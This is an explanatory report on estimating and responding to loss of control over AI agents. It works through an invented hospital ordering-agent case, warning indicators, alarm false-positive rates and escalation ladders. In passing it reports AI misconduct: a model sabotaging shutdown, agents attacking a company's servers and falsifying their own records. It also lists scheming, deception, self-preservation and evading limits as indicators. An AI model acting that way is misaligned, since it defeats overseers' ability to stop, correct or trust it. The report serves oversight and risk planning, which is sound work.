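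Dividing the problem into smaller questions probably helps the most. Few pharmacists or AI researchers could usefully estimate how likely a hospital group is to lose control of its AI agent this year, but a hospital pharmacist can say roughly how often somebody notices a wrong stock figure before the delivery leaves.

Forecasting panels work similarly, often with people chosen for their past accuracy. Their record on AI is not encouraging. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. That question was clearly defined and about the near future, and the forecasts could be checked against a result, which is harder to do with forecasts about loss of control.

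Questions about catastrophe offer no such feedback. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Nobody can check which group is closer, and averaging the two figures would only hide the disagreement.

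Agreement between experts can also mislead. People who have read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues may share the same mistake, so ten similar estimates can provide little more evidence than one. This is the same common-cause problem as in the hospital example, but here it affects the people making the estimate.

### Probabilistic risk assessment with broad bands

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines tests, calculations and expert judgement. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate which sequences of failures could damage a reactor core, and how often. In April 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues published a version for AI. They compare the difficulty of applying PRA to AI to that of modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

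Assessors using the method of Wisakanto and colleagues consider the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can act on and the parts of society it could affect. They suppose that each item in turn reaches the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then trace a path from that item to the harm and choose bands for its severity and likelihood, using reference examples. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The method deliberately covers many risks in modest detail because the researchers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

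The assessors also distinguish harm caused by incompetence, such as a hospital agent misreading an order and sending too little medicine, from harm caused by competence, such as an agent finding a clever way to keep deliveries on schedule after a pharmacist has suspended it. Ordinary accuracy tests measure the first kind of failure fairly well but may miss the second, so a likelihood estimate based only on error rates would leave out the failures closest to loss of control.

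Likelihood bands are typically a factor of ten wide, which is precise enough for the hospital. With β at 0.1 or 0.5, the yearly chance that all three safeguards fail is 1 in 93 or 1 in 20. Both fall between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, so the assessors don't need to settle the exact value of β. They do need to decide whether the safeguards are independent, because assuming independence gives 1 in 1,000, well outside the band. Bands cannot make up for missing evidence. Two teams that choose neighbouring bands may disagree by a factor of ten or more, and readers can only learn why if the teams have written down their reasons.

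### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

The research organisation SaferAI has gone further towards precise numbers, but for criminal misuse of AI, not loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, describe the method. The modellers choose representative scenarios and break each into a sequence of events. They estimate what would happen without AI, then use test scores and other indicators to judge how much AI changes each event. They combine the results into an overall estimate. SaferAI has built nine such models.

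Ziosi and colleagues give a simplified example involving ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A criminal group uses AI to collect the email addresses of small companies, write the malware and draft convincing messages. A modeller could start from the number of such groups, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much each success costs the victim. If AI doubled the number of attacks and raised the success rate by half, expected losses would triple.

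The least reliable step is probably the one from a test score to the real world. A model that solves twice as many hacking puzzles will not necessarily be twice as helpful to criminals. But the other parts have a solid basis. Carlucci and colleagues point out that cyber modellers can divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and have decades of evidence about real attacks. People modelling loss of control have no such catalogue or evidence.

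### A simulated probability of 12.8%

A June 2026 preprint attempted such a model for loss of control anyway, and put the probability that humanity loses control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval looks very narrow for an unprecedented event that could happen at any time over more than four decades, so the model's inputs need scrutiny.

The researchers drew a bow-tie diagram with six threats on the left, including deception by an AI system and resistance to shutdown. They gave each threat a starting probability and two or three safeguards, each with its own chance of failure. For deception, the starting probability was 20%, and the three safeguards failed 60%, 50% and 45% of the time. Multiplying these four figures gives 2.7%. They did the same for the other threats and added up the results. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which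 repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random values from a range around each input.

The simulation contributed very little to the headline figure. Anyone who multiplies and adds the central inputs on a pocket calculator gets 12.4%.

Most of the inputs have weak support. The researchers took them from books, surveys and reports, but repeatedly concede in their notes that the source gives no direct figure and that they inferred one. For example, they assumed that attempts to confine an AI system fail 50–70% of the time, based partly on informal experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to talk another person into letting it out. Other inputs came from experts' overall estimates of AI catastrophe. The researchers present the agreement between their result and expert estimates as support for the model, but that agreement is to be expected because the model was built from those estimates.

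The interval is narrow mainly because the model assumes that all 23 inputs vary independently, so values that are too high tend to be offset by others that are too low. Real errors may well all be in the same direction, because somebody who is too optimistic about one safeguard is likely to be too optimistic about the others. With every input at the bottom of its range, the model gives about 4%, and with every input at the top, about 30%. In the researchers' own sensitivity analysis, changing only the six starting probabilities gave results from 8.2% to 17.9%, well beyond both ends of the 90% interval.

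The model also assumes that safeguards fail independently. If the safeguards against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the central inputs would give a risk of about 38%. The researchers acknowledge that correlated failures could raise the risk, but this assumption affects the result more than all the random variation they simulated.

They report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and infer that measures to limit the damage mostly work. This is clearly a mistake, because their formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. The score is low mainly because it includes the chance that nothing happens. Without the 12.8% factor, it is about 14, which is off the scale because the model adds up six consequences that can occur together.

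Simulation can be useful when the ranges come from data and the model includes the links between inputs. It then shows how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, and which input most needs better evidence. In this case, it identified the starting probabilities, which are among the least certain numbers in the model. Running the simulation 10,000 times instead of 1,000 makes the average steadier but doesn't improve the inputs, which are still guesses.

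### Whether to use numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued, with good reason, that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. A trustworthy probability usually comes from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory, such as the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. Neither exists for an AI catastrophe, so estimates rest on personal judgement that nobody can check against results. Writing that judgement as "12.8%" makes it look like a measurement, and a government might impose large burdens on people because of it.

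Carlucci and colleagues examine each step of quantification and conclude that none works for loss of control. There is no established way to divide the pathways into measurable steps, no catastrophe has yet occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to provide reliable inputs. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, so the conclusion is unlikely to reflect a general objection to quantification.

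The absence of past catastrophes also provides little reassurance. After three years without one, the exact version of the clean-run formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the yearly probability of a catastrophe. That bound is too wide to use for planning, and it assumes next year's systems will be like last year's.

These objections apply most strongly to a single likelihood estimate for a global catastrophe, and less to assessments within a hospital or bank, where loss of control covers smaller events. The hospital group can divide its scenario into steps, count deviations in its logs and test each safeguard. It still can't measure how its agent tends to behave in a situation nobody has tried, and its assessors should record this as a gap rather than assign it a number.

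One reply from people who defend numerical estimates is to give ranges. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk standards do not require a single value, and that the EU's Code of Practice accepts anything from a verbal rating to a probability distribution. A range is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, as the preprint's interval shows. Verbal ratings are ambiguous, because one manager may take "unlikely" to mean once in five years and another once in 500 years.

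Another reply is that a number with stated assumptions is easier to criticise than a vague warning. For example, the preprint lists every input, so anyone can find the weak ones. Declining to give a number also doesn't avoid the judgement, because a hospital that puts an agent to work has decided that the risk is low enough, even if nobody wrote down an estimate.

The most persuasive reply, at least for ordinary organisations, is that comparing options takes less knowledge than estimating absolute risk. Suppose the hospital group can afford either a fourth safeguard of the same kind or a separate stock count that halves the share of failures with a common cause. Under the formula above, the stock count reduces the risk more whenever β is greater than about 2%. The group can therefore rank the two options without knowing whether β is 10% or 50%, or how many deviations occur each year. It can't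 use such comparisons to decide whether to use the agent at all, because that depends on how large the risk is.

For that decision, the assessors would need to write down an absolute estimate in a form that others can challenge. The hospital group might estimate that all three safeguards will fail together between once in 10 years and once in 100 years. It would record that this assumes one dangerous deviation a year, a one in ten failure rate for each safeguard, and a common cause for 10–50% of those failures, and that the estimate covers only accidental failures. If three dangerous deviations then appeared in the logs in the first month, the assessors would know which assumption to change.

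## How do likelihood and severity become a decision?

Most organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour, and the organisation deals with the risks in the red cells first. A safety committee can fill in a matrix in one meeting. The main alternative is expected loss, the likelihood of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 2% yearly chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $20,000 a year.

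### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. For example, a matrix might have two bands on each side, with borders at a yearly likelihood of 50% and a loss of $500,000. A risk below both borders rates "low", and a risk above only one of them rates "medium".

| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss a year |
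|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $150,000 | Medium | $90,000 |
| B | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| C | 15% | $600,000 | Medium | $90,000 |

The matrix ranks B last even though B has the largest expected loss. For A and B, it does worse than a coin toss, which would rank B above A half the time.

In this example, the more likely risks do less harm. Eight to Late (2009), a blog, explains in its account of Cox's proof that a risk matrix can rank risks worse than a random ordering would when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated like this. The pattern is probably common in loss of control, because staff catch most failures early and the worst outcomes happen only if several safeguards fail.

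A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating. If each band is a factor of ten wide, the expected losses of two risks in one cell can differ almost a hundredfold. A committee can limit ranking errors by numbering these bands in order and adding the likelihood and severity numbers instead of multiplying them. A risk that scores at least two points more than another then always has the larger expected loss, unless one of them is in an open-ended band. If the scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring risk may still have the smaller expected loss.

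Cox's test assumes that risks should be ranked by expected loss. A hospital might reasonably choose to rank a rare fatal failure above a frequent expensive one, but it should write that rule down instead of letting the position of the matrix's borders determine the ranking. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's criticism using the risks of tainted blood, accept that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores are particularly misleading when organisations use them to allocate resources, as a committee does when it funds the red cells first.

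### Expected loss in the hospital case

Suppose the hospital group can buy another safeguard for $20,000 a year. Its assessors have estimated that an incident would cost $0.25 million to $3 million. They put the yearly chance that all the existing safeguards fail at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, depending on how often the safeguards fail together. All these figures are invented. The middle column uses the estimate that assumes one failure in ten has a common cause.

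| Cost of an incident | Expected loss at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 93 | At 1 in 20 | Likelihood at which $20,000 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | $250 | $2,700 | $12,500 | 1 in 12.5 |
| $1 million | $1,000 | $10,800 | $50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| $3 million | $3,000 | $32,300 | $150,000 | 1 in 150 |

The safeguard pays for itself in three of the nine combinations if it removes the risk completely, and in two if it halves the risk. The assessors have good reason to doubt the 1 in 1,000 column, which treats the safeguards as independent, but even without that column the range runs from $2,700 to $150,000.

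The table also leaves out deaths. Counting one death at the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million would raise the expected loss from the worst incident to between $17,200 and $860,000 a year. The safeguard would be worth buying almost anywhere in the range, so the committee would probably learn more by asking a pharmacist which medicines have no substitute than by refining the probability.

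Expected loss also ignores whether the organisation would survive the loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $150 million has the same expected loss as a 1 in 20 chance of losing $3 million, but only the first might close the hospital group. An organisation's risk-bearing capacity is the amount of risk it can take without endangering its stability. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost–benefit analysis in general poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify.

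### What can settle the choice instead

One option is to set a limit on tolerable harm. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In British practice, this means taking a precaution even if its cost exceeds its benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

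If the hospital group used the same upper limit for deaths caused by its agent, an incident rate of 1 in 1,000 would be tolerable only if no more than 1 incident in 10 killed a patient. At an incident rate of 1 in 20, no more than 1 incident in 500 could kill a patient. The group would struggle to show that for a shortage of urgent medicines, so it would have to add safeguards or prove that the existing ones are independent. A hospital may have good reasons to choose a different limit, but it should choose before it sees the estimates, or people will be tempted to pick a limit that the agent already meets.

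Developers of advanced AI more often use capability thresholds, levels of model performance that trigger predetermined precautions. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds are a proxy for risk and often neglect conditions outside the model. Many developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. If the baseline keeps moving, each addition can look small while the total grows. A hospital would have the same problem if it compared each new permission only with what the agent could do the month before.

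Governments often plan for a reasonable worst case, which is the worst version of an event left after planners set aside highly unlikely ones. The UK does this in its national risk assessment. For the hospital group, the reasonable worst case might be that staff can't rely on the stock records and postpone 600 treatments. The group can use this to decide how many staff it needs for ordering by hand and how much stock to keep in reserve, without knowing an exact probability.

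Calling a worst case "reasonable" still involves an unstated judgement about its likelihood, and planning for a single scenario can mean preparing for the wrong event. The UK's COVID-19 inquiry recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

It also helps to look for measures that work against many failures. The UK Government (2025) describes an "all hazards" approach in its Resilience Action Plan. It builds some common systems for responding to any crisis, alongside its plans for specific risks, because it cannot predict exactly how a crisis will unfold. Reserve stock would help the hospital group if its agent failed, and also during a supplier's strike or a ransomware attack. Robust decision making, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as common in climate and disaster planning, is a more formal version of this approach.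 Analysts test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success instead of calculating the best option for one forecast. The method remains largely untested for advanced AI.

A measure that is easy to reverse needs less evidence. The group could lower the cap on transfers for three months and raise it again if deliveries suffered. Dismissing the clerks who know how to order by hand would save money immediately but could take years to undo, so it should require much stronger evidence that the agent is reliable.

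If the $20,000 pays for a weekly hand count of urgent medicines, the hospital group can decide without settling the probability, because the count also catches theft and typing errors and is easy to stop after a year.

### How much effort extreme scenarios deserve

These tests are harder to apply to scenarios in which humanity permanently loses control of advanced AI, and expected loss is little help. Stix and colleagues put the loss from human extinction at $543.5 trillion. At that figure, a yearly chance of one in a million would justify spending up to $543.5 million a year to remove the risk, while a chance of one in a billion would justify up to $543,500. No record or test can distinguish between these probabilities, so the budget depends on which one the assessor assumes.

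People who want to prioritise loss-of-control scenarios stress that the harm would be irreversible. Organisations normally improve their safeguards after a failure, but nobody could do so after permanently losing control. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) warns that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years and perhaps lead to permanent human disempowerment. It acknowledges that the 2026 incidents did no significant damage but argues that nobody can count on that continuing.

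The speed of progress is their other main argument. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI systems fully automate AI research. In November 2025, three of its authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. If they are right, a plan based on today's agents could be out of date before an organisation has finished testing it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to critics, rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

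That label comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They apply it to scenarios that depend on unproven assumptions about future systems, though research might confirm or refute those assumptions. They doubt the probabilities given for these scenarios, and they argue that nobody knows whether some proposed remedies would reduce the risk or increase it. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, would leave many services dependent on the same models, so one flaw could affect them all. They also think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

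They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit harm from whatever happens. In May 2026 they added in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so restrictions can't gain much time. Their own account of government suggests a weakness in this approach, because resilience requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate and they call the policy response so far underwhelming.

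The incidents of 2026 changed some of their views. Their newsletter essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) concedes that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. But they also think the incidents support their view that change will be continuous, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while it was still far from causing serious harm. This is only partly convincing, because two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure never noticed the breaches, and undetected incidents can't be counted as evidence against the theory that warnings will be visible.

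The two sides nevertheless agree on many policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both sides say that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other defences ready in case its training fails. They also support independent audits, whistleblower protection, public information about developers' safety measures and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor also list measures that would help in any future, including early warning systems and compulsory reporting of harmful events.

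*AI 2027* expects controls to fail without alignment as systems become increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies invest in it. Licensing and bans on openly available models might help contain a superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject both as brittle. They would cautiously encourage open releases and competition instead, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

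The dispute should make little difference to a hospital or a bank, because limiting an agent's access, reporting incidents and keeping a fallback make sense on either view. It matters more to a developer, which cannot recall a model it has published for download. That favours delaying publication when the danger is unclear, but it is a weaker argument for giving governments new powers over releases, since Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such powers would keep expanding.

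### What to write in the risk register

A risk register is the list in which an organisation records its risks and what it has decided about them. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that it also document the scope, the assumptions, the method used to find each risk and every later change. An entry for the hospital case, again with invented details, might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A pharmacist suspends the agent because its stock figures are wrong. The sub-agent continues to move stock, the other safeguards fail, and hospitals run short of urgent medicines. |
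| Severity | 50 to 600 postponed treatments, costing $0.25 million to $3 million. Deaths are possible and not included in the cost. |
| Likelihood | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 a year |
| Assumptions | One dangerous deviation a year; each safeguard fails one time in ten; up to half of those failures have a common cause; the agent is not working against staff; each postponed treatment costs $5,000. |
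| Decision | Pay for a weekly hand count, because it is independent of the stock records and helps against other errors. |
| Owner | The chief pharmacist |
| Review date | Six months after approval |
| Events that force an earlier review | A new or updated model, a new permission or tool, a change in how the agent delegates work, a failed safeguard test, or a second dangerous deviation within a year |

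The owner should be a person rather than a committee, with enough authority to get the assumptions checked. The entry should keep the ranges even if managers also want a colour rating, because a later reader can't recover the ranges from "amber".

A review date alone is not enough, since a supplier might replace the model the day after the review. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI was wrong to rely on an assessment made at the start of its test. Alabi argues that each capability an agent gains during a task should prompt a reassessment of what it can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue. Nobody can update a register that often, so software has to handle changes within a task, and the register can cover lasting changes. The chief pharmacist also has to hear about lasting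 changes, so the hospital group should require its supplier to announce model updates in advance, and its IT staff should not be able to grant the agent a new permission without notifying the owner of the entry.

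## What signs should set the plan in motion, and who decides?

Staff may have to start a contingency plan within minutes, so somebody has to decide beforehand which observations will start it and who may act on them. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, suggests checking whether employees know what counts as an incident and who can make the "no-go" decision to stop operations. It also recommends recording how a system normally behaves, so that staff can tell when something is unusual.

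### A method from intelligence work

During the Cold War, US intelligence analysts listed the preparations an enemy might make before an attack, such as moving troops or stockpiling equipment, and watched for them. This method is called indications and warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted it to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

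An indicator is something to watch for, such as an AI system resisting shutdown, and an indication is evidence that it has happened. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

They propose seven indicators, based on published research, interviews, two tabletop exercises and four closed meetings with AI companies and other experts. The last column of the table lists what a deployer might notice without access to the model.

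| Indicator | What the AI system does | What a deployer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues other goals while appearing to cooperate | Very little, except explanations that don't fit its actions |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people or weak oversight | Complaints, or staff who keep approving odd requests |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or omitting facts | Reports that contradict independent records |
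| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Activity after a stop order |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or data beyond its limits | New network connections, unusual requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal nobody intended | Targets met by harmful or pointless means |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less compliant with safety rules | Worse results over time, but often not the cause |

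Deployers are best placed to see unauthorised resource acquisition, because they own the accounts and networks involved. Scheming is the hardest sign for them to detect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would look for it in gaps or inconsistencies in the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), but a supplier may not share that reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could later read one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its servers.

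A deployer can only partly detect drift. It can't inspect a model that its supplier hosts, but it can give the agent the same test orders every week and compare the answers.

### From observations to a warning level

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues turn indications into a warning level from 0 to 5:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
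| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

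Suppose the hospital group's ordering agent requests access to a supplier account it doesn't need. As an isolated incident in real use, this would be level 2. If the agent's daily report leaves out the request, that may be deception, and two indicators in one system make level 3. If the agent then keeps ordering after a pharmacist suspends it, that is a third indicator and raises the incident to level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

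The levels are harder to apply to real events. It is unclear whether an event that meets only one of the conditions for level 4 qualifies. If it does, any AI fault that causes measurable harm counts as "severe". The Hugging Face incident could be level 1, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation, or level 4, because they damaged a real company's security.

In the original hospital scenario, the sub-agent keeps moving stock because an old credential still works. This doesn't clearly match any of the seven indicators, so the level could be 0 while medicines are leaving the building. The scheme has this gap because it is mainly meant to help policymakers follow the risk from AI in general. A deployer can use the indicators but needs its own triggers.

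The analogy with military intelligence is also limited because an army usually needs days or weeks to prepare an invasion, while the first visible sign that an AI agent is out of control may be its first harmful act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems can act faster than people can respond, and that loss of control may happen in ways nobody has foreseen. They haven't tested how well their indicators predict loss of control.

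### Signs that staff can check

The most useful signs for an ordinary deployer are ones staff can check without knowing why the agent acted. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, as in these invented hospital examples.

| Sign | Example | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action after a stop order | A transfer begins after the suspension | The stock system's log | Somebody approved the transfer earlier and it was waiting in a queue |
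| Unexpected data transfer | A large file goes to an unfamiliar address | Network records | A supplier has moved its servers |
| Permission used outside the task | The agent opens staff records | Access logs | An administrator gave one login several purposes |
| Report that doesn't match independent records | The agent reports more boxes delivered than the ward scanned | Barcode scans | The ward scans deliveries late |

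The agent must not be able to edit the records that staff use to check it. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records, so an agent's own account is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

An alarm also has to reach somebody who will act on it, unlike Knight Capital's unread emails. An alarm about the ordering agent should go to one named person, or to a second if the first doesn't answer. It should include what happened, which medicines are at risk and what the recipient is allowed to do about it. If ten transfers set off alarms for the same reason, the software should combine them into one, so that staff don't face several alarms at once as the 737 MAX pilots did.

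Some failures, such as an agent ordering slightly too little each week, have no single event that could set off an alarm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends borrowing a practice from financial services, where firms monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The hospital group could track how often staff have to correct the agent's orders, and investigate if the rate rises well above normal.

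### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous, where a session is one run of the agent from instruction to result. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented, but few people would call such a monitor inaccurate. In a million sessions:

  • 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 99 of them.

  • 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

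Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. In general,

share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are dangerous, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Catching every dangerous session would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

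How much this matters depends on the number of sessions. The hospital group's assessors assumed one dangerous deviation a year, which would fit an agent that runs 10,000 sessions a year. The monitor would raise about 101 alarms a year, or two a week. Staff could easily check that many, but after dozens of false alarms they might stop taking new ones seriously. A developer with a million sessions a day would get more than 10,000 alarms daily. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the developer would need over 200 people working eight-hour shifts to check them all.

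An alarm that is real one time in 100 can still be worth acting on if the response does less than about a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. Holding one session's transfers for a short check probably meets that test, but stopping all orders for five hospitals probably doesn't. The response can therefore start with a minor, reversible step and become more disruptive only as the evidence gets stronger.

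In the hospital, the first alarm could pause the session's transfers while a second check compares the agent's report with the barcode scans. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, both would flag 198 sessions in a million, of which 98 would be dangerous. The pharmacist would hear about roughly two cases a year, and one of them would be real. But if the group released transfers whenever the second check found nothing, it would miss about 2% of dangerous sessions instead of 1%. The second check would add very little if both checks relied on the same wrong stock figures.

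The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the circumstances. If one suspension in ten failed, as the assessors assumed, and the same monitor looked for transfers after each suspension, 11 out of 12 alarms would be real. A transfer after a suspension therefore justifies a much stronger immediate response than an unusual transfer at another time.

The group would still have to measure how well its monitor works. Dangerous sessions occur only about once a year, so waiting for real ones would take far too long. The group could instead plant harmless imitations and count how many the monitor misses. By the rule of 3/n, the monitor would need to catch all of about 300 imitations to support the claim that it catches 99% of dangerous sessions. Even then, the result would not cover an agent that deliberately avoids the monitor.

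### Thresholds that people agree on beforehand

In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and no clear consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control or on which AI capabilities could lead to it. They recommended that governments and developers agree on criteria for detection.

There still seem to be no agreed thresholds. In July 2026, RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* listed pre-agreed escalation thresholds among the priorities participants identified. Individual agencies may have unpublished thresholds, but these would not help a hospital or a developer that has never seen them.

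Gomez and colleagues tried to write such criteria for incidents that may need an international response. Applying their eight criteria to ten documented incidents meant escalating five, issuing a lower-level alert for two and discarding three. Several of their design choices would also suit a single organisation.

One option is to let certain events trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues include on their list a developer losing control of a model and someone copying a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) out of the developer's systems. Similarly, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. They think early escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. For the hospital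 group, a transfer after a stop order should trigger escalation even if no ward has run short yet.

They also group incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period. Five small stock errors at five hospitals may look trivial to each pharmacist but point to one fault in the agent.

A threshold also has to be based on data that somebody has. "Serious disruption to patient care" is a poor trigger if nobody on duty can measure it. The EU's digital resilience rules for financial firms use measurable thresholds, such as more than 10% of users affected or a duration of more than 24 hours. A hospital could state its limits just as plainly, though they would need to be much lower for an urgent medicine.

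Gomez and colleagues chose ten notable incidents to look for cases that the criteria would miss, so their test gives little evidence of how many false alarms the criteria would raise in ordinary use.

### Who may restrict, suspend or shut down

An escalation ladder is a list of increasingly drastic responses, with the evidence and authority that each one requires. An invented version for the hospital group might look like this:

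| Step | Evidence needed | Who may order it | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hold** the session's transfers | One alarm | The stock system does it automatically | The hold stays, and wards order urgent medicines by telephone |
| **Restrict** the agent, so that a person approves each transfer | A second, independent record supports the alarm | The duty pharmacist | The duty IT engineer decides |
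| **Suspend** the agent and cancel its sub-agents' access | Two different signs in one session, or a monitor that has stopped working | The duty pharmacist or the duty IT engineer, acting alone | The stock system cancels all the agents' access |
| **Shut down** the agent and order by hand at all five hospitals | Activity after a suspension, or stock records that staff can't rely on | The chief pharmacist or a named deputy | The senior manager on site orders the shutdown |

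Staff should be able to skip steps. If a sub-agent keeps moving stock after a suspension, they don't need to try restricting it first. The stock system should block those transfers immediately while someone contacts the chief pharmacist.

The agreed waiting times, plus the time needed to carry out the order and confirm that it worked, have to fit within the time to harm. If a shortage could hurt somebody within an hour, an escalation ladder that gives each of three people half an hour to answer is too slow. Staff also need to test the contact list at night and on holidays, when the chief pharmacist is least likely to answer.

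More people should have the power to stop the agent than to restart it. If the fallback is ready, a mistaken suspension means some lost work and perhaps a late delivery. Restarting too early can repeat the original failure, so only the chief pharmacist or the deputy should approve a restart, after somebody has corrected the cause. People who suspend the agent in good faith should not face blame for a false alarm, because otherwise they will wait for certainty that may not come in time.

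Written evidence requirements might have changed the decision at OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to let the run continue. On a ladder like the hospital's, the agents' unauthorised message board, which the responders had already found, would have justified at least a restriction. The on-call staff would then have had to explain any decision not to act. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the later attack.

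### Automatic triggers and human decisions

Automatic triggers are fast and work at any hour. Gruetzemacher gives examples from other fields: stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall rapidly, power grids disconnect when their frequency becomes abnormal, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. For AI systems, he suggests similar measures within an organisation, such as limits on how fast a system can make decisions on its own.

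Those older triggers depend on quantities that instruments can measure and that have a fairly clear safe range, but no instrument can tell whether an AI agent is deceiving its users. Automatic triggers therefore work best with simple facts, such as the number of transfers in an hour or any transfer after a stop order. People are better at judging ambiguous signs, such as whether an unusual order is due to a fault or an outbreak of flu.

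The number of false alarms also limits which responses are worth automating. Shutting down the hospital's agent at every alarm would mean about 101 shutdowns a year, 100 of them unnecessary. The same errors would be tolerable if each alarm only put one session on hold.

Human responders can be slow, as OpenAI's were on 19 July. They can also be tired or reluctant to stop something their colleagues depend on, and an agent may give them a convincing explanation for what it has done. A reasonable compromise is to make the first protective step, such as a hold or suspension, automatic and let people overrule it.

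Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should also fail safe, so that if something compromises the breaker, the system disconnects. In a hospital, disconnection is only safe if staff can still get medicines to patients. An adversarial agent might learn where a limit is and stay just below it, or set off so many holds that frustrated staff raise the limit. The person who owns the risk should approve any change to a limit, and somebody should look for activity that repeatedly stops just short of one.

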